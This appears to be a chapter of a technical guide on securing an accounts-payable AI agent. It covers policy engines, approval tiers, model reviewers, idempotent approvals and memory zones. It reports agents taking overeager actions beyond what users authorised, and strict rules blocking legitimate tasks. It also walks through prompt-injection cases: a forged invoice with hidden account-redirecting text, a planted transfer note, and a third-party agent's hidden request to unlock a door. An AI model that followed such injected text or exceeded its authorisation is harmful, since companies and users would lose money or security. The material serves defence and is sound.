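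A company that builds its own policy engine can enforce many of the rules that Claude Code's built-in controls can't, because it can give the engine facts that those controls lack. An engine with access to the release calendar could enforce the rule about publishing. Yan suggests that agent platforms show beside each written rule whether a control enforces it. Builders can do this themselves by listing every security instruction in the prompt with the code that enforces it, which also identifies the instructions that rely on the model to follow them.

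### Checking arguments as well as tool names

In many agents, the code restricts only which tools the model may use. This doesn't protect the accounts-payable agent, which needs `draft_payment` for its job, because a payment to the right supplier and a payment to a thief use the same tool with different account numbers.

Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check on tool-call arguments in the published code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a builder restrict which tools are available, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were permitted. They may check that an account number has the right format, but that would not stop a payment to a thief's account.

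Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the change in a mock payment system. Stripe's toolkit can limit an agent to certain actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The frameworks leave the check to the builder, who may not realise it is missing. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these vulnerabilities, and he could not examine what Stripe's remote servers check.

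The gap matters more with cheaper models, which companies often use for high-volume work such as processing invoices. In his tests, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. He wrote the scenarios himself, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either rate.

His own control, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the tool is on the list, the restricted arguments have approved values, and any amount is within its limit. If repeating a call could do harm, ScopeGate also requires a key that identifies the request, so that it can recognise repeats. It blocked all 48 of his prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. Because he designed both the control and the tests, these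 results are weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined outsider.

He also found that an early version refused any amount above the limit but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so the check never refused it. A safe rule accepts only finite numbers within a stated range.

### Five rules and three calls

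The accounts-payable agent can do its job under five rules.

| Rule | Applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading invoices, orders and supplier records | Allow if the responsible person may read them too |
| 2 | Drafting a payment | Deny unless the account is the one on file for the order's supplier and carries the label "verified" |
| 3 | Drafting a payment | Deny if the invoice already has a draft, or if the run's total to accounts verified in the last 30 days would exceed £2,000 |
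| 4 | Drafting a payment | Allow a positive amount up to the order's unpaid balance; escalate a larger one |
| 5 | Requesting a change of bank details | Always escalate |

If several rules apply to a call, denial takes precedence over escalation, and escalation over approval. The engine denies any call that no rule mentions and any call that causes an error in the engine.

Suppose Harlow Packaging invoices the company for £3,200 against order 4471. The verified account on file ends in 118 and has been there for two years. The agent asks to draft a payment of £3,200 to that account. The call passes rules 2 and 3, and rule 4 allows it because £3,200 is unpaid on the order. If the invoice had included an unexpected £40 freight charge, rule 4 would have escalated the call.

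Now suppose the invoice is forged and contains a claim, in white text, that Harlow has moved to an account ending in 902. The model acts on the claim and issues a call to draft the same payment to the new account. Rule 2 denies the call because the account doesn't match the supplier's record, and the engine returns that reason.

The model then tries to fix the mismatch by requesting a change of bank details. Rule 5 escalates this third call, so a clerk has to phone Harlow before the details can change. Although the agent has done what the attacker wanted at each step, the company has lost only the clerk's time.

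Payment for undelivered goods would still pass, because the order database doesn't show deliveries. If the warehouse records what it receives, the builder can add those records to the state and require payments to match them.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Rule 1 depends on the responsible person's rights as well as the agent's. An agent that logs in as the clerk can do everything the clerk can, including tasks unrelated to invoices. The company's records also can't show which of the two acted. An agent with its own identity avoids both problems, but it may have rights that its user lacks.

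For example, the agent can read the whole invoice mailbox, including legal bills that a clerk in the packaging department should not see. If the engine checks only the agent's rights, the clerk can learn what those bills say by asking the agent for a summary. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' permissions, cites the 1988 paper in which Norm Hardy named the problem.

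The remedy is to give the agent its own identity, record whom it is acting for, and allow a call only if both have the right to make it. This protects the legal bills, but it doesn't stop a forged invoice, because the clerk is entitled to have suppliers paid. Stopping that attack requires checking the call's arguments.

The proxy can also limit each credential to a single task. For each invoice, for example, it can obtain a credential that covers one order and one draft payment and expires after ten minutes.

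Single-use credentials don't always stop an approval from being used more than once. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that crash or retry and then receive a fresh credential under the same approval. For example, if a clerk approves the £3,240 payment and the harness crashes just after sending the draft, the restarted harness finds the approval, obtains a new credential and drafts the payment again. To prevent this, the system that issues credentials must keep a permanent count of how often each approval has led to an action, and store it outside the prompt, where a summary or a restart can't erase it.

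Agents can also pass work to sub-agents. A sub-agent should never have more rights than its parent, and usually needs far fewer. If the accounts-payable agent asks a sub-agent to find the payment terms in a long contract, the sub-agent only needs to read that contract. The engine can check in code that the sub-agent's rights are a subset of its parent's. Macaroons, a type of credential from 2014 that *AgentCap* also cites, suit this well because a holder can add restrictions before passing one on but can't remove any.

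Limiting a sub-agent's permissions isn't enough if it can ask a more powerful agent for help. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a web-search agent and a smart-lock agent that exchanged messages. The search agent came from a third party and had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. It had no access to the lock itself, but the smart-lock agent unlocked the door at its request. An attacker could also get the door unlocked by planting the request in a web page read by a search agent that has no hidden instructions.

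The engine should check a request passed between agents against the permissions of the agent that started it. The search agent isn't allowed to open doors, so the engine should deny its request to open one, no matter which agent passes it on.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no single person or program controls every step of a sensitive transaction. It extends Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege from a single action to a whole process. In the accounts-payable system, a buyer creates the purchase order, a clerk verifies the supplier's bank details, and the agent matches the invoice and drafts the payment. An attacker who takes over the agent still needs a real order and a verified account.

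An extra permission added for convenience can undo this. If the agent could create a missing order whenever an invoice arrived without one, a forged invoice could lead it to create the order that justifies the payment. Creating orders and drafting payments are each reasonable on their own, so the builder has to look at combinations of permissions.

The same principle applies to people. The engine should record who requested each change of bank details and reject that person's approval of it. Otherwise a dishonest clerk could ask the agent to submit the request and then approve it.

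### Who writes the rules

Someone in the finance department could write the five rules above in an afternoon, because the company already keeps lists of suppliers, accounts and orders. Many agents have less predictable jobs. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. A note planted in her transaction history tells the agent to send the money to Eve instead. A handwritten rule can't distinguish the two payments unless it lists everyone Alice might want to pay. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models to supply the rules, or the facts that the rules need.

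*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools and arguments, and code then blocks every call that isn't on the list. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a revised policy.

An attacker could be behind a policy revision, so Progent requires approval for any revision that would allow new calls. Other revisions take effect automatically. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any call satisfies the new policy but not the old one. For example, an agent that learns its user's name on the messaging service Slack can restrict its messages to that name without asking. If an injected e-mail leads the model to request permission to send mail to a stranger, the solver detects that the new policy would allow more, and the revision needs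 approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can draft useful policies, but little evidence about the benefit of refusing expansions.

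The model's judgement matters most when it drafts that first policy. If the policy is too broad, the solver has no earlier one to compare it with, and the excess permissions become its starting point. Progent lets a company add fixed rules that no drafted policy can override, and the accounts-payable agent would need them. Progent also assumes an honest user, so a clerk who asks for something improper might get a policy that permits it.

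**Rules about the flow of information.** SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules govern where information may flow. It labels each tool by properties such as whether its output is trustworthy and how sensitive its action is. It then graphs how information moves between users, agents and tools during a task. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

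SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, including confused-deputy attacks, while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But it allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule can let a harmful action through. A language model assigned many of the labels, with people checking them, and another model chooses which past information to bring into a new task. Users can also permanently exempt a flow that SEAgent has asked them about, which weakens its mandatory access control.

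The rule about untrusted sources would stop the accounts-payable agent from working, because every payment it drafts starts with an outsider's e-mail. The company would have to make an exception for these e-mails, but forged invoices arrive the same way, so the company would still need to compare the account number with the supplier's record.

**Attributes inferred by a model.** Ma and colleagues ask a model whether the user wants an action at all, the request is clear, the action is risky, the tool serves the user's goal, and the arguments follow from the request. Code then applies nine fixed rules in order. In Alice's case, the model classifies the payment tool as serving her goal but Eve's account as not following from her request, so the fourth rule denies the call.

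The researchers tested MetaPermit in 7,545 attack cases on each of two models. The attack success rate fell from 26.5% to zero on Qwen3-235B and from 2.9% to 0.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The 0.1% represents six cases, and the researchers found that no harmful call had run in any of them. They also gave the system 95 harmful calls directly, with text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. The text changed the answer about risk for 17% of the calls, but every call still failed on another question.

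Fixed rules don't guarantee consistent decisions. Ma and colleagues report that MetaPermit gave the same decision in all 20 runs for 21 of 50 queries, compared with 16 of 50 for a model that simply answered yes or no. That is a 31% improvement, but MetaPermit's decisions on the other 29 queries still varied between runs.

MetaPermit suits Alice's request because she named Bob. A clerk who tells the accounts-payable agent to process today's invoices names no account, so the correct account number has to come from somewhere else. The model must then judge whether the account on the invoice is reasonable, and the forger has tried to make it look reasonable. Ji and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in CaMeL, an earlier defence that plans the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. In their attack, a homeowner asked the agent to give her daughter door access, and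 the daughter's ID was in a recent message. A line planted in the message replaced the ID, so the agent followed the planned steps but gave access to the wrong person.

| Approach | Where a model's judgement enters | If no rule matches | Successful attacks in the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules (ScopeGate) | Nowhere in the decision | Deny | 0 of 48 prepared attempts; 0 of 29 adaptive ones |
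| Progent | Drafting and revising each policy | Deny | 39.9% to 1.0%; 70.3% to 3.9% |
| SEAgent | Labelling tools; selecting past information | Allow | 0% |
| MetaPermit | Answering five questions about each call | Deny | 26.5% to 0%; 2.9% to 0.1% |

The tests used different models and attacks, so the results in the last column can't be used to rank the approaches. The accounts-payable agent should use handwritten rules wherever the company has a reliable record to check against. It can still use a model's answers to add restrictions, such as escalating a payment that looks odd, as long as those answers can't override a denial.

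### When strict rules block useful work

The main objection to detailed rules is that they stop agents from doing legitimate work, and MetaPermit's results partly support it. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-235B completed under attack. The first four task sets come from AgentDojo and the last three from AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended and may require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way.

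| Tasks | No defence | MetaPermit | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65% | 77% | 74% |
| Slack | 67% | 50% | 61% |
| Travel | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| Banking | 71% | 65% | 61% |
| Shopping | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| Daily life | 61% | 15% | 0% |
| GitHub | 69% | 19% | 0% |

On the office and travel tasks, MetaPermit helped the agent finish more work, probably because injected instructions no longer distracted it. On the open-ended tasks, MetaPermit prevented most of the work that the unprotected agent could do. The loss was smaller with MiniMax-M2.7, but its GitHub score still fell from 54% to 30%. Some of CaMeL's losses come from poor planning rather than strict rules. Ma and colleagues found that in CaMeL's runs on MiniMax-M2.7, the model often wrote an incomplete plan and stopped after looking up the information.

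Progent reports that agents stayed about as useful as before, but every request for more permissions was approved in its tests. A company that refused some requests would presumably block some legitimate work. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so reviewing them may not take long.

Telling agents why a call was blocked recovers some of the lost task completion. In 70 cases where MetaPermit had blocked a call, agents that received the specific reason completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 53% after a generic refusal and 50% after no refusal message. The sample is small. Giving a reason can also help an attacker, although the attacking model in Mellafe Zuvic's test gained nothing from it.

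How much the objection matters depends on how much freedom the agent needs. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money. A supervised agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people deal with the exceptions. At the highest level, people set only broad goals. An agent at that level would probably have losses like those on the open-ended tasks, and its owner would have to choose between more risk and less useful work.

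The accounts-payable agent belongs at the supervised level. Before turning the rules on, the company can run them against last quarter's invoices and count the legitimate payments they would have stopped. If the rules wrongly stop 2% of 300 daily invoices, a clerk has to handle six more by hand each day.

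## Escalating sensitive actions for approval

Two of the accounts-payable agent's rules send calls to a person. Rule 4 escalates a payment that exceeds its order's unpaid balance, and rule 5 escalates every change of bank details. In both cases the engine lacks a fact that a person could find out, such as whether Harlow Packaging has changed banks. But people can review only a limited number of requests properly, so the builder has to choose which actions to escalate.

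### Sorting actions into tiers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also considers whether an action affects other people and how sensitive its data is. The table applies all four criteria to the accounts-payable agent.

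| Action | Can the company undo it? | Loss if it is wrong | Effect on outsiders | Sensitive data | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or supplier record | Nothing to undo | Small while the data stays inside | None | Yes | Run |
| Draft a payment within the order's balance and below the review threshold | Until the next day's payment run | At most the threshold | Slight | No | Run |
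| Draft a larger payment | Until the next day's payment run | The whole sum | Slight | No | Ask |
| Request a change of bank details | Yes, but not the payments already sent | Every payment until somebody notices | The supplier goes unpaid | Yes | Ask |
| Draft a payment to an account not on file | Until the next day's payment run | The whole sum | The supplier goes unpaid | No | Refuse |
| Create or edit a purchase order | Yes | Every false invoice that the order then matches | Slight | No | Refuse |
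| Send supplier records outside the company | No | Bargaining power, perhaps a legal claim | Suppliers lose confidentiality | Yes | Refuse |

An action belongs in the approval tier that its riskiest feature requires. For example, sending a price list to a stranger moves no money, but it belongs in the tier for irreversible actions because it can't be undone.

A clerk can't approve anything in the "refuse" tier. The agent either doesn't need these actions for its job or has a safer way to get the same result. For example, once a clerk has verified a supplier's new account, a payment to it becomes an ordinary draft.

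An action's tier also depends on the system around the agent. A wrong payment draft is fairly harmless until the next day's payment run, because somebody can still delete it. If the company switched to instant payments, it would have to move more payment drafts to the "ask" tier.

In the *Two-Dimensional Framework*, a person decides every action that no rule allows or denies. This makes sense for a coding agent, since nobody can list every useful command in advance. The accounts-payable engine denies unlisted calls instead, which keeps them out of the clerks' queue.

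### When a review is worth its cost

The table leaves the review threshold open. To set it, let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, r the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and C the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the company expects to lose p × L × (1 − r) and also pays C. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when:

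```text
p × L × r > C
```

Suppose a supplier sends two invoices, one for $50,000 and one for $200. One payment in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), the clerk catches half of those (r = 0.5), and a review costs $3, or four minutes at $45 an hour. Reviewing the large payment saves 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $25 on average, so the engine should escalate it. Reviewing the small one saves $0.10, so the engine should let it through. At these rates, a review saves more than it costs only for payments above $6,000.

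Changes of bank details are different because the share that are fraudulent (p) and the share of frauds that a check catches (r) are both higher. If 2% of changes are fraudulent, each fraud would divert $20,000 before the supplier complained, and a phone call catches 90% of frauds, then each call saves $360 on average.

Nobody knows p precisely, and an estimate ten times too low would put the threshold at $6,000 when it should be $600. The rule also doesn't account for how badly a single large loss could hurt the company, so a cautious finance director might require a review above some fixed sum regardless of the formula. C should include the cost of wrongly refusing legitimate payments as well as the clerk's time.

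The formula treats each action separately, which suits invoices, but in longer tasks one early mistake can spoil many later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to place checks in these tasks. In its study of 48 people, checks along the way reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The model minimises time rather than harm, so it can't be used to set a limit on payments.

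### Approval fatigue

The value of r tends to fall as requests multiply, though the formula makes it look fixed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

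An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk handling the company's money. Anthropic also published the results to support its automated alternative. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% matters even if both figures are too low for clerks. At r = 0.05, reviewing the $50,000 payment would save only $2.50, less than the review costs.

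Adding requests can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose a clerk reviews 20 payments of $50,000 a day and catches half of the harmful ones, saving an average of $500 a day. The company then adds 200 payments of $200 a day, and r drops to 0.4. Reviewing the small payments saves $16 a day, but savings on the large ones fall by $100 a day, and the extra reviews cost $600 a day.

People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

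Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. Yan asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw only 10.9 prompts on average but blocked about 40% of the seven.

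People in the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The study doesn't establish why. Approving these actions wasn't always a mistake, since some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But the result is a reason for the finance department to set the accounts-payable agent's tiers, with firm limits, instead of leaving each clerk to choose.

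### Model reviewers

Another option is to have a second model review the agent's actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without review, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and is set to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first stage flagged.

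Anthropic tested auto mode on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions (actions that went beyond what the user had authorised), and on synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Benign actions blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

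The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and injected text in a tool result can't reach the classifier. However, the classifier can't tell where the values in a call came from. If the accounts-payable agent proposed a payment to the account ending in 902, the classifier couldn't tell whether the number came from the supplier record or a forged invoice.

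In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions. That makes it a good replacement for someone who approves everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance that a session of 200 benign commands includes at least one wrongful block is:

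```text
1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55
```

About 55% of such sessions would therefore be interrupted at least once. In practice, errors probably cluster around unusual tasks, so fewer sessions would be interrupted. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one customer, about 10% of sessions included a denial, justified or not. Under the same assumptions, sessions would have to be only about 26 commands long to produce a 10% rate.

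Most of these interruptions are minor. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

OpenAI offers a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

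With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The sandbox still removes most of the need for approval, as Claude Code's sandbox did when it cut prompts by 84%. In tests on synthetic cases, auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it doesn't check what a model does inside the sandbox.

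In a comparison that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with auto-review. This is weak evidence about the reviewers themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's models even without auto mode, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

The accounts-payable agent could use a model reviewer to look for anything unusual in the payments that its rules allow. A review might cost only a cent, so under the formula it is worthwhile for almost any payment. The reviewer should be able to escalate a payment but not approve one that the rules have escalated. A change of bank details needs a phone call, which reasoning about the tool call can't replace.

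### What a request should show

A reviewer who sees only the action awaiting approval can miss that it completes a forbidden workflow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of supplier invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

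They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
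| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The final step, arranging those facts around the consequence, may have helped too, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either layout.

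By this measure, r rises from 0.45 with a short description to 0.76 with the best layout. For the $50,000 payment, that increase is worth about $15 and takes 17 more seconds of the clerk's time. A real clerk would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests than the volunteers did, because harmful requests are rare in practice but made up half of those the volunteers saw.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that a request quote the original restriction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to its evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the user could recover from a mistake. For the forged Harlow invoice, a request that follows this advice might look like this:

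```text
HELD: change of bank details
Supplier        Harlow Packaging
Change          account ending 118 -> account ending 902
Company rule    "Phone the supplier on the number already on file."
Source          e-mail from outside the company   [open]
Effect          all later payments go to 902; £3,200 is due tomorrow
Not known       whether Harlow sent the request
Can we undo it? the record, yes; settled payments, probably not
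No answer       refused at 16:00; account 118 stays on file
Decision        [refuse]  [approve: name the person you spoke to]
```

The harness should fill in this form from its own records and the company's databases. If the agent wrote the text, an injected instruction could make it describe the change as a routine correction. The form marks any missing information, so the clerk knows what to find out. Asking for the name of the person at Harlow makes it harder to approve the change without calling.

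Approval requests need to be clear even for simple commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

### Timeouts, refusals and standing approvals

If nobody answers an approval request, the engine should refuse the action, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged invoice on a Friday evening and wait for the payment to go through without approval. Claude Code follows this principle when it runs without a user, ending the session if auto mode blocks too many actions.

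Refusing late requests can delay legitimate payments, so the deadline should leave time for a deputy to answer before the payment run. The agent can process other invoices in the meantime. When an approval arrives, the engine must recheck the call against its other rules, since somebody may have paid the invoice by hand while the request was pending.

A refusal should also apply to more than the single call. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If a clerk refuses Harlow's new account, the engine should block every request to add that account, however the agent words it, until a clerk reopens the matter.

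Many tools let users avoid repeated questions by approving a whole type of action once. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex both offer approvals that last for a session or longer. This is risky because the user judges one action but permits many others. Someone who permanently allows `python3 setup.py` also allows every later version of that script, including one that an attacker has changed.

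These permissions are often very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks off. When auto mode is on, it ignores such broad rules because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier.

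Each approval for the accounts-payable agent should cover one action with exact values. If the agent changes the amount or the account, it needs a new approval. When clerks keep approving the same harmless request, the finance department can write a permanent rule that allows such requests within set limits, and test it on past invoices.

### Storing approvals

Approvals, and the number of times each has been used, belong in a database that the agent can't change. If the only record of an approval is in the prompt, a forged invoice could include the line "the finance manager has approved this", and the model might treat this as a real approval. Shah and Kathrotia add that harnesses sometimes undo an agent's recent steps after an error. This would also erase the record of any approval used in those steps, even if a payment had already gone through.

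The count matters because agents sometimes repeat an action when they aren't sure it worked. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents unclear results for 282 kinds of risky action, such as payments. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation had been lost and 46% after a timeout. These rates apply after something has gone wrong, so duplicates would be much rarer in normal use.

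Single-use credentials gave no protection in these tests, because a system that tracked only credentials issued a new one for every repeated request.

Xu and colleagues prevent this by tracking the approval itself. For the accounts-payable agent, the process would work as follows:

1. When the clerk approves a payment, the database records the exact action, the clerk's decision and the number of permitted uses, normally one. A repeated request under the same decision finds this record and doesn't create another.
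2. Before sending the draft, the engine marks the approval as "prepared" and gives it a unique key. The database allows only one request to make this change, so two overlapping requests can't both use the approval.
3. The engine sends the draft with the key. If the payment system has already received that key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't create a second draft.
4. When the confirmation arrives, the engine marks the approval as "committed". If the harness crashes before then, it finds the approval still marked "prepared" after restarting and sends the draft again with the same key.

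This process prevented every duplicate in testing, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers deliberately crashed and restarted the software. It took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The engine also has to detect when two differently worded calls would do the same thing. An early comparison method missed 13.9% of such pairs, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. For the accounts-payable agent, rule 3 adds some protection by denying a second draft for the same invoice, but it can miss the duplicate if the first draft hasn't yet appeared in the payment system's records.

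The third step depends on the payment system. If that system ignores the key, the engine can't determine after a crash whether the first draft went through, and resending it might pay the supplier twice. In that case, the engine should leave the approval marked "prepared" and have a clerk check the payment system before anything else is sent.

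## Dividing the agent's memory into zones

The agent can't write to the database of approvals, and much of its other information needs similar protection. A note the agent saved last month can cause a wrong payment today, and a summary written for a buyer can reveal prices to a clerk. Builders therefore divide the agent's memory into zones, each with its own rules on who may read or write to it.

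### Where an agent keeps information

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores: the working context, the session history, persistent memory, and the environment the agent acts on. The table also lists shared caches and the state on the inference server (the machine that runs the model), because they need their own rules.

| Store | What it holds for the accounts-payable agent | How long it lasts |
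|---|---|---|
| Working context | The current prompt, with the instructions, the invoice and recent tool results | Until the harness shortens it or the run ends |
| Session history | The full transcript of a run | Until the company deletes it |
| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier runs, such as Harlow Packaging's usual payment terms | Across runs |
| Workspace files | The attachment and the worker's output | Until the harness destroys the sandbox |
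| Shared caches | Results that several agents reuse, such as last quarter's spending by supplier | Until they expire |
| State on the inference server | The model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed | Until the server discards it |

Information moves between these stores throughout a run. The harness copies an invoice into the prompt, replaces old messages with a summary, and saves notes that it loads again a month later. A restriction on one store is of little use if it disappears when the harness copies the content to another.

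### Keeping secrets in and untrusted text out

Memory zones protect confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't read it, such as a supplier who wants to see a competitor's prices. Integrity here means keeping content from gaining more authority than its source deserves. For instance, an account number from an e-mail must not replace a verified one.

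Researchers working for the US Air Force wrote down a set of rules for each aim in the 1970s. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a program may read information up to its own level of secrecy and may write only to places at that level or above. A program that reads secret files therefore can't copy them into a public one. The Biba model applies the reverse rules to trust. A program may read only information at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to places that are no more trustworthy. For a program p and a piece of information x:

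```text
                 p may read x if            p may write x if
Bell–LaPadula    secrecy(x) ≤ secrecy(p)    secrecy(x) ≥ secrecy(p)
Biba             trust(x) ≥ trust(p)        trust(x) ≤ trust(p)
```

The two models restrict copying in opposite directions. Suppose the supplier records are secret and trusted, while e-mail to and from outsiders is public and untrusted. Bell–LaPadula would let a program copy an account number from an e-mail into a supplier record, because that reveals no secret, but Biba would forbid it. Copying a supplier record into an e-mail to a stranger would be allowed under Biba, because it does the record no harm, and forbidden under Bell–LaPadula. A single scale from "low" to "high" sensitivity can't express both restrictions, so each piece of information needs a secrecy level and a separate trust level.

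The accounts-payable agent has to compare e-mails with supplier records, which both models allow if the builder gives it access to secrets but treats it as untrusted. It may then read both sources but write only to places that are secret and untrusted, so it cannot change a supplier record or e-mail a stranger. Drafting a payment needs an exception, which the policy engine grants when the account matches the verified record.

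### Zones for the accounts-payable agent

Microsoft recommends using code to separate agents' memory by user, agent and tenant. A tenant is an organisation whose data must be kept apart from everyone else's.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent works for two subsidiaries with different suppliers. Each subsidiary is a tenant and gets its own copy of every zone in the table. Within a subsidiary, the zones differ by task and sensitivity.

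| Zone | Agent may read | Agent may write | Who else writes | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Yes | No | Finance department | Until replaced |
| Verified supplier records | The supplier on this order | No, but it may request a change | A clerk who has phoned the supplier | Until replaced |
| Workspace for this invoice | Yes | Yes | The worker that opens attachments | This task |
| Supplier notes | Notes on this supplier | Only through a check in code | Clerks | 90 days |
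| Negotiations and disputes | No | No | Buyers | As company policy requires |
| Approvals, limits and action log | No | No | Policy engine and harness | As auditors require |

Microsoft's guidance lists items that should never enter an agent's memory, including credentials, payment data and government identity numbers. The unprotected agent described at the start kept suppliers' bank account details in its own memory. In this design, the agent looks them up in the verified records each time, so there is only one copy to protect and correct.

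The harness deletes the workspace after each invoice, so supplier notes are the only zone through which text from one invoice can affect how the agent handles a later one. These notes therefore need the most careful checks.

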